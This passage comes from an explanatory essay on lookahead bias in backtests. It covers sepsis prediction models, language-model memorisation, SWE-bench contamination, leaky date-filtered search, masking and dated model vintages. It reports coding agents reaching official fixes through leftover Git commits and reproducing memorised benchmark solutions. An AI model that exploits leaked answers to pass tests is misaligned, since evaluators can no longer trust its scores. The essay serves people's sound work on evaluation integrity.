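The 0.87 includes predictions made after sepsis had begun, which is plain lookahead bias. The 0.62 is harder to classify. Every input was in the record when the model made its prediction, so a point-in-time database would have allowed them all. But the record already contained orders from doctors who suspected sepsis, and antibiotics were among the model's inputs. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics might help a manager plan beds, but it can't alert that doctor to sepsis they already suspect. Once Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after such orders, the model did no better than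 guessing.

Part of that last drop occurred because predicting earlier, with less data, is harder. The score of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That 0.09 drop is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15, so reliance on doctors' actions may explain less than half of the Epic model's loss. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

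These results are for the original version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated scores the software produced in real time during 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

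The second version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUROC also depends on which scores researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they evaluated every prediction separately. The highest score is a fair measure of whether an alert ever went off, but a nurse looking at a patient's current score can't know whether it will turn out to be the highest.

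### Safeguards

Medical researchers declare a prediction time, their name for the as-of date, before they choose the inputs. They have to set it by the same rule for patients with and without the outcome. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common mistake in which researchers use the records of sepsis patients up to the onset and those of everyone else up to discharge. The model can then identify patients who never developed sepsis from events typical of the last days in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator. The Epic results suggest that the prediction time should also come before the decision the prediction is supposed to inform.

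Researchers then remove everything that entered the record after the prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the software stored an entry, not the time staff entered for it. Entries with no time can be placed at the end of the stay, as *TWICE* does with diagnoses. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from online course records, adds an automatic check. Its program cuts off each data source at the prediction time before combining them, records the latest timestamp behind each group of inputs, and stops if any timestamp falls after the cut-off.

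Free text needs more care. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) point out that notes about comfort care or family meetings record a decision doctors have already made, so predicting death from them produces nothing anyone can act on. They advise checking when each note was written and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, then without the last 48. They concede that excluding those hours also discards genuine warning signs.

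Another safeguard is to train on admissions up to some date and test on later ones. Lasko and colleagues treat the same hospital at a later time as a new site, because its patients, tests and working habits will have changed. Testing on a later period can show whether a model still works after such changes, but it won't expose a leak that recurs every year. Ramadan and colleagues split their admissions by date and still got 0.97, because coders had also added the codes after discharge in the test period.

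The replay test can find a different kind of leak, introduced by the researchers' own software. Albu and colleagues recommend running a patient's complete record through the pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares the inputs, and then running it again with only the entries up to each prediction time. The outputs should be the same. Suppose a patient's temperature was 37°C at noon and 39°C at six, and the pipeline fills the gap at three o'clock with the midpoint, 38°C. When it receives only the entries up to three, it has to carry forward the 37°C, and the mismatch shows that the first run used the later reading.

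*EdgeReMIND* (2026), which predicts new links in changing networks, applies a strict form of this test. One program calculates the inputs from the stored history, a separately written program calculates them from events received in order, and the results must match bit for bit. *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026) describes a variant for recordings of brain activity. The researchers add artificial spikes to otherwise flat recordings after the cut-off, and the pipeline passes only if its output for the period before the cut-off barely changes.

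A replay test depends on accurate timestamps. If the nurse's 11:31 entry is timestamped 8:00, the piecemeal run will also release it at 8:00. The outputs of the two runs will match, so the test won't detect the leak.

Language-model agents carry out tasks using tools such as search and email. Their evaluators can directly copy three of these safeguards: the declared prediction time, the removal of later entries and the replay test. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) applies the first two to simulated company records. Before the agent uses the records, the software restores each one to its state at the chosen moment, so an incident resolved overnight still appears as open. It also rewords text that mentions later events.

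An agent's memory needs the same treatment. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) audits a data-search system that keeps traces of earlier searches. Even if every document has the right date, those traces may come from searches made after the as-of date. The audit therefore requires every remembered item to precede the simulated search. It also logs enough detail for an independent program to reject a run that breaks this rule.

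In a replay test of an agent, evaluators should compare the files, search results and memories the agent receives in each run, since a language model may word its answer differently each time. Validation on a later period is harder to apply to language models, because a test period later than the evaluator's other data may still fall before the model's training cutoff. The replay test won't reveal this problem, because the model has the same weights in both runs.

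## How does the future get into a test of a language model?

Even when an analyst gives a language model only records from before the as-of date, the model may remember what happened afterwards.

### Memory in the parameters

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much a model can recall. They used a fixed version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, and asked it for economic and market figures by name and date alone. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, without the date, and asked when they had appeared. The results cover 1990 to September 2023 and the 17 months after that:

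| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500, correct direction since the previous day | 81% | 46% |
| Headlines, exact date correct | 47% | 8% |

A small error isn't always a sign of memory. Given the two previous closing prices, GPT-4o also had an average error of only 0.6% after the cutoff, because the index rarely moves far in a day. Its predictions of the direction of the move are more revealing. With the same two prices, they were right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

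Its memory of individual shares was patchier. For 2014 to 2023, its month-end prices were off by an average of 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 whether Amazon's capital spending rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020. They supplied no text, yet it gave "up", the correct answer, a probability of about 97%. But Amazon in the pandemic is an extreme case. The researchers also tested the model on a large sample of earnings calls, in which a company's managers present its results to investors. For 96% of the calls from before the cutoff, it gave "up" and "down" a combined probability below 20%, which suggests that it remembered little about most of them. Lookahead bias is therefore probably worst for dramatic events and for the famous companies that small trading studies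 tend to use.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no sign of recall after the cutoff, but their headline test leaves some doubt. The model dated 8% of the later front pages to the exact day, far more than it would by guessing among hundreds of days. Some headlines probably contain clues, such as an election. Its training data may also include a little information about the months after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials announced only on 8 November. The researchers caution that newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, so the answer could have been a guess.

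A model that can recite a figure on request may not use it in a forecast. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for later knowledge in the forecasts. They gave Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. They told it to consider only information available up to the call, but 6.8% of its answers contained the term "COVID-19", which did not exist in 2019.

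Less obvious traces were more common. When the researchers repeated the exercise with calls from 2018, 2.2% of the predicted risks for 2019 mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak, compared with 8.0% of those for 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms raised the shares to 19.7% and 26.6%. An analyst reading a forecast of supply-chain trouble would have no reason to suspect that the model had used knowledge of later events.

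In a second test, Sarkar and Vafa gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. This result is harder to interpret than that of the pandemic test because Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies after the elections, so both the model's memory and later edits to the text might have helped it.

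Tests like these can prove that later information got in, but they can't show what the model would have predicted without it, which is what a backtest needs to measure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues present this as a formal result. If a model trained through 2023 correctly forecasts growth in 2015, it may have reasoned well or remembered the figure. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have made its own error or imitated what forecasters were saying in 2015. Unless the evaluator adds a further assumption, no answer rules out any forecast the same model might have made if trained only through 2014.

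The problem also affects tasks other than forecasting. The researchers' test is whether a human analyst would answer differently if she knew what happened next. She would copy the same reported profit out of a document either way, but she might find a 2007 article about house prices alarming rather than optimistic if she knew about the 2008 crash. Listing the "risks" in a 2007 earnings call involves the same kind of judgement, even though it looks like copying.

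### Published answers to a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported fault that has since been fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies a set of hidden tests. Each task is in effect a backtest, with the moment before the fix as its as-of date. But the report, the fix and the discussion around them are public, and later versions of the project usually still contain the fix, so a model trained on public code may well have seen it.

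OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI first became suspicious when its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

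OpenAI then automated the questioning, using its model GPT-5. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of another model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

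The company questioned three models in this way. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix from a task number and a fragment of the description, including the exact condition that the fix added. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description, the new pattern for checking usernames, and the line numbers of the change from a task number alone.

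These examples aren't equally strong. The fragment given to GPT-5.2 said that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of a two-line fix from that. Guessing a comment's wording, or a task's subject from its number, is much harder. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, or how much this raised the model's score.

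In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts divided each fault report into pieces and revealed them one at a time to a model that had no access to the code. After each round, they checked the model's answer for details it hadn't yet received. Every model they tested produced clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to memorised solutions, since a model can sometimes infer the rest of a report from its beginning. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found that models could name the faulty file from the report alone in up to 76% of tasks, but they may sometimes have inferred the answer, because reports often mention the part of the program that failed.

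The benchmark also has defective tasks, a problem unrelated to training data. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not in the description. OpenAI had picked out difficult tasks, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 500, but at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are defective.

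Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises scores. The two faults also interact, because when a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model can pass by remembering the name. If none of the 82 tasks could be solved without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains would then have reflected memory more than skill.

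### Web searches and question wording

Forecasting systems often search the web before answering. To backtest one, researchers ask it questions whose answers are already known and tell the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked whether these filters work. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the as-of date to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

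| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Many pages had changed since their publication date. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile tests that was first published in 2017 but had been updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the printed date doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A missing event can also be a clue, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war.

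The study measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff, the model scored 0.244 without search and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108, so nearly all the benefit of searching came from the leak.

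In practice the inflation would usually be smaller. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and in the leaky condition they supplied only leaky pages. A real system would find about five of those among more than seventy clean ones. They also used the same model to rate the pages and make the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters on 76% of a sample.

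A search limited to old pages can still reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date only became associated with politics when rioters stormed the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. A model can also get later facts from its standing instructions, without any search. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

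Sometimes a model can deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the answer is already known. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, and a researcher uses it to test a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could not yet be yes. A model that knows it is 2025, and that the researcher already has the answer, can deduce that it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. They recommend keeping only questions for which the researcher could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test.

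Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers. One dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that unless it had happened. Even simple programs that learned to spot such clues answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

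### Repositories that contained the fix

Most software projects keep their code in a repository managed by a program called Git. The repository stores every past version of the code and a record of each change, called a commit. In a SWE-bench task, the model works in a copy of the repository set to the version before the fix. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but in 2025 some copies were found to still contain later commits, so a model could display the official fix with an ordinary Git command. The maintainers called this a bug and patched it.

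Related benchmarks had the same problem in 2026. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software for a version covering several programming languages cleaned only the Python repositories. Task descriptions also sometimes included the number of the proposed change, which led models straight to it. After a clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. The Qwen drop is only six tasks and could be chance.

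*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a similar test on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6% when the later commits were removed, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between 3 and 4 points. Opus had directly opened the commit containing the fix in 4.7% of tasks, which is too few to explain its whole 6.9-point drop. It may have seen other fixes while listing the commit history, and some of the difference may be noise.

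How much a model gained depended on whether it inspected the Git history. When the researchers told two Qwen models to do so, the later commits raised their scores by 17 and 21 points. This kind of leak can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores, since it favours those that happen to check the history. But its effect is much easier to measure than the effect of information memorised in the parameters, because evaluators can delete the later commits and run the same tasks again.

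### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to consider only information available at the time. When Sarkar and Vafa left this instruction out of their test with the 2019 earnings calls, the share of answers containing "COVID-19" rose from 6.8% to 12.2%. The instruction had removed nearly half of the most obvious leaks, but its effect on less obvious ones is unknown.

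Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing it knew from after 2010, then asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They measured how often it correctly identified whether growth exceeded 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the model answered for 50 of the quarters after 2010 and got 98% of them right, which was as accurate as it was for the earlier period.

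The researchers emphasise that figure, but the results depended heavily on where they put the instruction. When they put it in both the system prompt and the user's message, the model refused to answer for 38 of the later quarters and was right in 69% of the other 13. With the instruction in the user's message alone, it refused for 32 and was right in about 67% of the other 18. So the model often followed the instruction by refusing to answer, which leaves a backtest without forecasts for those quarters. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the remaining answers were free of later knowledge, because the model may have been imitating a forecaster who lacked it.

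The instruction also worked badly for share prices. When the researchers asked for the S&P 500's closing level and told the model to use no information from after the previous day, its average error for dates before its real cutoff rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

### Masking names and dates

Another remedy is to hide which company and period a text describes. If the model can't identify an earnings call as Apple's from 2018, it can't recall what Apple's shares did next. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a language model to replace the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements of earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the calls. After this masking, one call mentioned only delayed shipments, a network of design centres and a large order from an unnamed location. GPT-4o still correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the first quarter and 2018.

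It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies, and in 31% of calls by small ones. Sarkar and Vafa got a similar result with GPT-4, which named 70% of companies after they removed the company's name, and 61% after they also removed its products.

Dates were easier to hide. For six of the seven technology giants that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested, GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for less than 10% of each company's calls, though it did so for 93% of Apple's. Hiding the date prevents a model from recalling a particular quarter's return, but its memory of which companies did well over the following years is still enough to bias a long backtest. Short texts are safer. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o named the company only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

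*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) reports that a language model given only a company's name predicted restatements, which are corrections to accounts the company has already published, almost as well as one given the full transcript of the call. The model's apparent skill at reading transcripts may therefore have come mostly from knowledge of which companies later got into trouble. Masking did not stop it from recognising the companies.

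Masking can also improve a backtest for a reason unrelated to lookahead bias. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin had a language model rate news headlines as good or bad for a company, then simulated trading on the ratings. Within the training period, profits were higher when company names were removed from the headlines. Removing the names should have lowered profits if memory of later returns was helping the model.

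Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. For example, a model trained on mostly favorable text about a carmaker might treat news of a safety recall as less serious than it is. The effect was strongest for large companies, about which a model has the most information. It also persists after the training cutoff, when lookahead bias is no longer a concern, so masking may be worthwhile even in live trading.

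The two effects bias results in opposite directions. Comparing masked with unmasked results therefore shows only which effect is larger, and a researcher who finds no difference can't conclude that there was no lookahead bias. Masking may also remove information that is legitimately needed for the forecast. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" might mean one thing from a manufacturer and another from a technology company.

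### Suppressing recall while the model answers

Training a separate model on text up to each date, as Yan and Tang did in *DatedGPT*, keeps later knowledge out, but doing so at the scale of the leading models would be extremely expensive. Some researchers instead try to subtract that knowledge from an existing model's answers, as Li, Wang and Ma (2026) do with FinCAD, the method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*.

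A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model twice and combines the scores:

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,M(x_{\text{ctx}}) - \alpha\,M(x_{\text{prior}})\big)$$

*M* stands for the model's scores. The first input, *x*<sub>ctx</sub>, contains the financial data for the decision. The second, *x*<sub>prior</sub>, contains only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out what the model has memorized. The strength of the correction is α (alpha). Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 with the first input, which makes "buy" 73% likely. With the second input, it scores them at 3 and 0. If α is 1, "buy" gets 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and "sell" gets 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, so the probability of "buy" drops to 27%.

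FinCAD has to correct for what a model learned about later events without removing its general leaning towards a company. A model may favour Nvidia on a given date because its training data covered the next quarter, or because it favours Nvidia on most dates. FinCAD therefore prompts the model to say whether the share rose or fell after the given date, and compares the model's confidence with its average for the same company on twelve other dates. It makes a correction only when the model is more confident than usual, and the correction is larger for companies where confidence varies a lot from date to date.

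The researchers backtested five small models on five famous American companies. FinCAD reduced Qwen2.5-14B's returns over 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45%, and on Nvidia the final value of a $100,000 investment dropped from $1.09 million to $237,000. For 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD hardly changed the results on the same five companies, as one would expect if it removed memory and little else. But it also moved the 2025 results for two smaller companies by about 10% in either direction.

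A lower return isn't necessarily less biased. Someone who bought Nvidia shares at the start and kept them would have ended with $1.38 million, more than the model made even with its memory intact. A correction that makes the model trade worse for any reason would also lower its returns.

The comparison of rankings is better evidence. The researchers ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, once for 2010 to 2020 and once for 2025. If memory distorts the earlier ranking, a good remedy should bring it closer to the later one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

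| Remedy applied to 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Names replaced | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.48 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |

Masking and instructions made the old backtest a worse predictor of later performance, while FinCAD made it slightly better. But the improvement is based on eleven models and a single year, and it disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B. They describe FinCAD as a partial remedy, with no way to check how much memory remains. At a fixed strength, it also lowered one model's result on a school mathematics test by 21 points. It needs the model's internal scores, which companies often don't reveal for their leading models, and the researchers haven't tried it on models larger than 14 billion parameters.

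In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) use two small helper models instead. They train one on material to forget and the other on material to keep, then shift the large model's scores by the difference between the helpers' scores. This made Google's Gemma 3 much less likely to recall memorised company takeovers, with almost no loss on a general test. But the evaluator has to gather the material to forget, and this is harder for everything that happened after 2010 than for a list of takeovers. The method is also sensitive to formatting. If the helpers predict a ticker symbol where the large model predicts a company's name, the difference between the helpers' scores is mostly noise. Neither of the finance experiments was a backtest.

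### How often researchers discuss these biases

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems based on language models, from studies up to September 2026. The studies reported splitting the data in time order for 50 of these systems and some control for survivorship bias for 48. But a split in time order doesn't help if the model's training cutoff falls after the test period.

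Awareness seems to be lower in finance research more broadly. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 for *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They looked for five biases, including lookahead and survivorship bias, and no single one came up in more than 28% of the papers.

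## Does walk-forward testing work for language models?

Walk-forward testing, a standard method in finance, keeps a model from learning about later events, whereas instructions, masking and FinCAD are meant to deal with such knowledge once the model has it. The analyst fits a model on data up to some date, tests it on the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats.

### The procedure

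An analyst with data from 2015 onwards might want to test her model on each year from 2018. She sets the as-of date to 31 December 2017 and fits the model on data from 2015 to 2017. She then freezes it, runs it through 2018 and records the result. Next she moves the as-of date to 31 December 2018, refits the model with 2018 added to the training data, and tests it on 2019. She repeats this for each remaining year, then joins the results into one record and calculates its Sharpe ratio.

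At each refit she can keep all the old data, which gives an expanding window, or drop the oldest year, which gives a rolling one:

| Test year | Expanding window | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2015–2017 | 2015–2017 |
| 2019 | 2015–2018 | 2016–2018 |
| 2020 | 2015–2019 | 2017–2019 |

The choice of window can change the result. Suppose her rule buys shares that have risen recently, and she uses past data to choose whether "recently" means 3 months or 12. The 12-month version did far better in 2015, and the 3-month version did slightly better in each year since. At the end of 2018, the rolling window no longer includes 2015, so she would switch to 3 months. With the expanding window, which still includes 2015, she would stay with 12. An expanding window makes better use of scarce data if the pattern is stable, but a rolling window adapts faster if the pattern changes.

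Each forecast uses only data available by its as-of date, but all the forecasts come from one history. A rule that happened to sell bank shares before they fell in 2008 will look good in any walk-forward test that covers that year, and nobody can rerun the crisis to see whether the rule was sound or lucky. Shorter steps don't help much, since moving forward by a month instead of a year gives twelve times as many results about the same events. The analyst can also try several window lengths and report the best one, which brings back selection error.

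### The cost of a refit

Refitting the share-buying rule takes a fraction of a second, but refitting a language model means repeating its pre-training. Yan and Tang needed about 2,000 hours on an A100, a graphics chip common in AI research, to train each of their DatedGPT models. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as much text, would take about 20 million hours. A twenty-year backtest with monthly refits would need 240 such models, which would be too expensive to be practical.

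Data is an obstacle as well as money. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that this approach needs both retraining for each cutoff and heavy curation of the training data. Old text is also scarce. FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, holds 15 trillion English tokens, but its earliest pages date from 2013.

So evaluators instead either test the unchanged model on newer questions or use models small enough that they can afford to refit them.

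### New questions for the same model

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a programming benchmark that its developers planned to keep extending with new problems. Each problem comes from an online programming contest, so the date it became public is known. To test a model, an evaluator counts only the problems from contests held after the model's training cutoff. LiveBench, also from 2024, takes questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and regularly replaces some of the questions.

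A problem published after a model's training cutoff may still be a variation on an earlier one that the model has seen, and the evaluator has to trust that the stated cutoff is accurate.

Fresh questions are also scarce. If a benchmark gains 30 problems a month and a model's cutoff was three months ago, the evaluator has 90 fresh problems. If the model solves half of them, its score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The evaluator can wait for more problems, but by then the developer may have released a newer model with a later cutoff.

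When the questions change, scores from different months are no longer comparable. Suppose model A solves 60% of the spring problems but only 48% of the autumn ones, and model B, released later, solves 55% of the autumn ones. The autumn problems were harder and B is the better model, but B looks worse if its autumn score is compared with A's spring score. The evaluator can find this out only by running A on the autumn problems, which is impossible once A's developer has withdrawn it.

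A fair comparison of several models has to use problems that appeared after the latest training cutoff among them, so adding a newer model can make most of the other models' results unusable for the comparison. Benchmark developers could repeat some questions in every edition to make scores comparable across editions, as examination boards sometimes do. But the repeated questions would end up in training data, just as the questions in any fixed benchmark do.

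Evaluators can also use dated questions to check whether scores drop at a model's training cutoff. Live forecasting tests go further by using questions whose answers don't exist yet. But none of these methods can recreate a long backtest. For example, questions written after 2025 can't directly show an investor how a model would have handled 2008.

### Small models with a cutoff for every year

Refitting small models produces model vintages, which are models trained the same way but with different cutoffs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such set, ChronoGPT, whose yearly cutoffs start in 1999 and now run to 2024. Each model continues the training of the one before. The researchers forecast each year with the previous year's model, which amounts to a walk-forward test with an expanding window.

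Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in date order and saved a copy for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. This produced twelve models from one pass through the text, but the later ones had seen more text as well as newer text. Yan and Tang avoided the difference in quantity by training each of their twelve DatedGPT models from scratch on about the same amount of text, with cutoffs that also run from 2013 to 2024.

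DatedGPT dates each page of its training text by when a program copied it from the web. A page written in the 1990s but copied in 2015 counts as 2015 text, so the earlier models miss some old material, but their training text includes nothing written later. The copy also doesn't change after that day, so it contains none of the later edits that search engines' date filters failed to exclude.

Post-training is harder to keep free of later information, because the example conversations that teach a model to follow instructions often come from recent models. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen a large set of examples. They kept about 425,000 that it classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999, and used these for every vintage. Yan and Tang used a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to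 turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, but allowed it only words from the page and a list of connecting words. A script discarded anything that broke this rule. The model's knowledge of later events could still have influenced which facts it picked, though probably not by much.

He and colleagues checked for leaks by having each vintage complete sentences about major events. The models were right in 76 of 80 cases from before their cutoffs and in none of 76 from after them. A similar test on the names of US presidents gave 67 correct answers out of 83 before the cutoff and none after it. For example, the 2016 vintage completed "Took office in 2017: President" with "Martin Luther King". These results make large leaks unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against small ones, because the models often fail to recall things that were in their training data.

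### How far the dated models lag

Kelly and colleagues compared the latest vintages with small models that have no such date limits: two versions of Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, and Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, and on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. The last column shows the average score across these and five other tests.

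| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-easy | Seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 53.2 | 52.0 | – |
| Kelly and colleagues' model | 4 billion | 72.2 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, small | 1 billion | 62.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3, larger | 4 billion | 76.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 76.0 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that eliminating lookahead bias sacrifices "very little" performance is generous. Their model comes close to the larger Gemma on HellaSwag, but its average score is 11 points lower, about level with a Gemma a quarter of its size. They attribute the gap mainly to scale rather than the date limit. This is plausible, because their own models improved a great deal with more parameters and text, but they haven't yet shown that the gap closes.

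The gap with leading models is much larger. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. In Yan and Tang's tests, the latest instruction-trained vintages of all three families scored between 23% and 25%, no better than guessing. Leading models score about 90%. A backtest with a dated model therefore can't show how a leading model would have performed in the same year.

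He and colleagues propose a more modest use for ChronoGPT, as a lower bound on how much predictability remains without leakage. They had models classify news headlines from 2007 to July 2023 as favourable or unfavourable for a company's shares, then simulated buying the first group and betting against the second. ChronoGPT, always using the previous year's vintage, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model trained on text covering nearly all of those years, achieved 1.76. Since 0.95 is 54% of 1.76, they argue that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains.

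The remaining 46% can't all be attributed to lookahead bias, because Llama-3.2-3B is also a more capable model. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reached only 0.38 despite its later training data, so the choice of model can matter more than how recent its training data is.

### Does training on the future raise the score?

Researchers can use model vintages to give the same task to a model whose training data stop before the as-of date and to one whose data continue past it. Yan and Tang found that the later model did better, while Chen and colleagues mostly found that it did worse.

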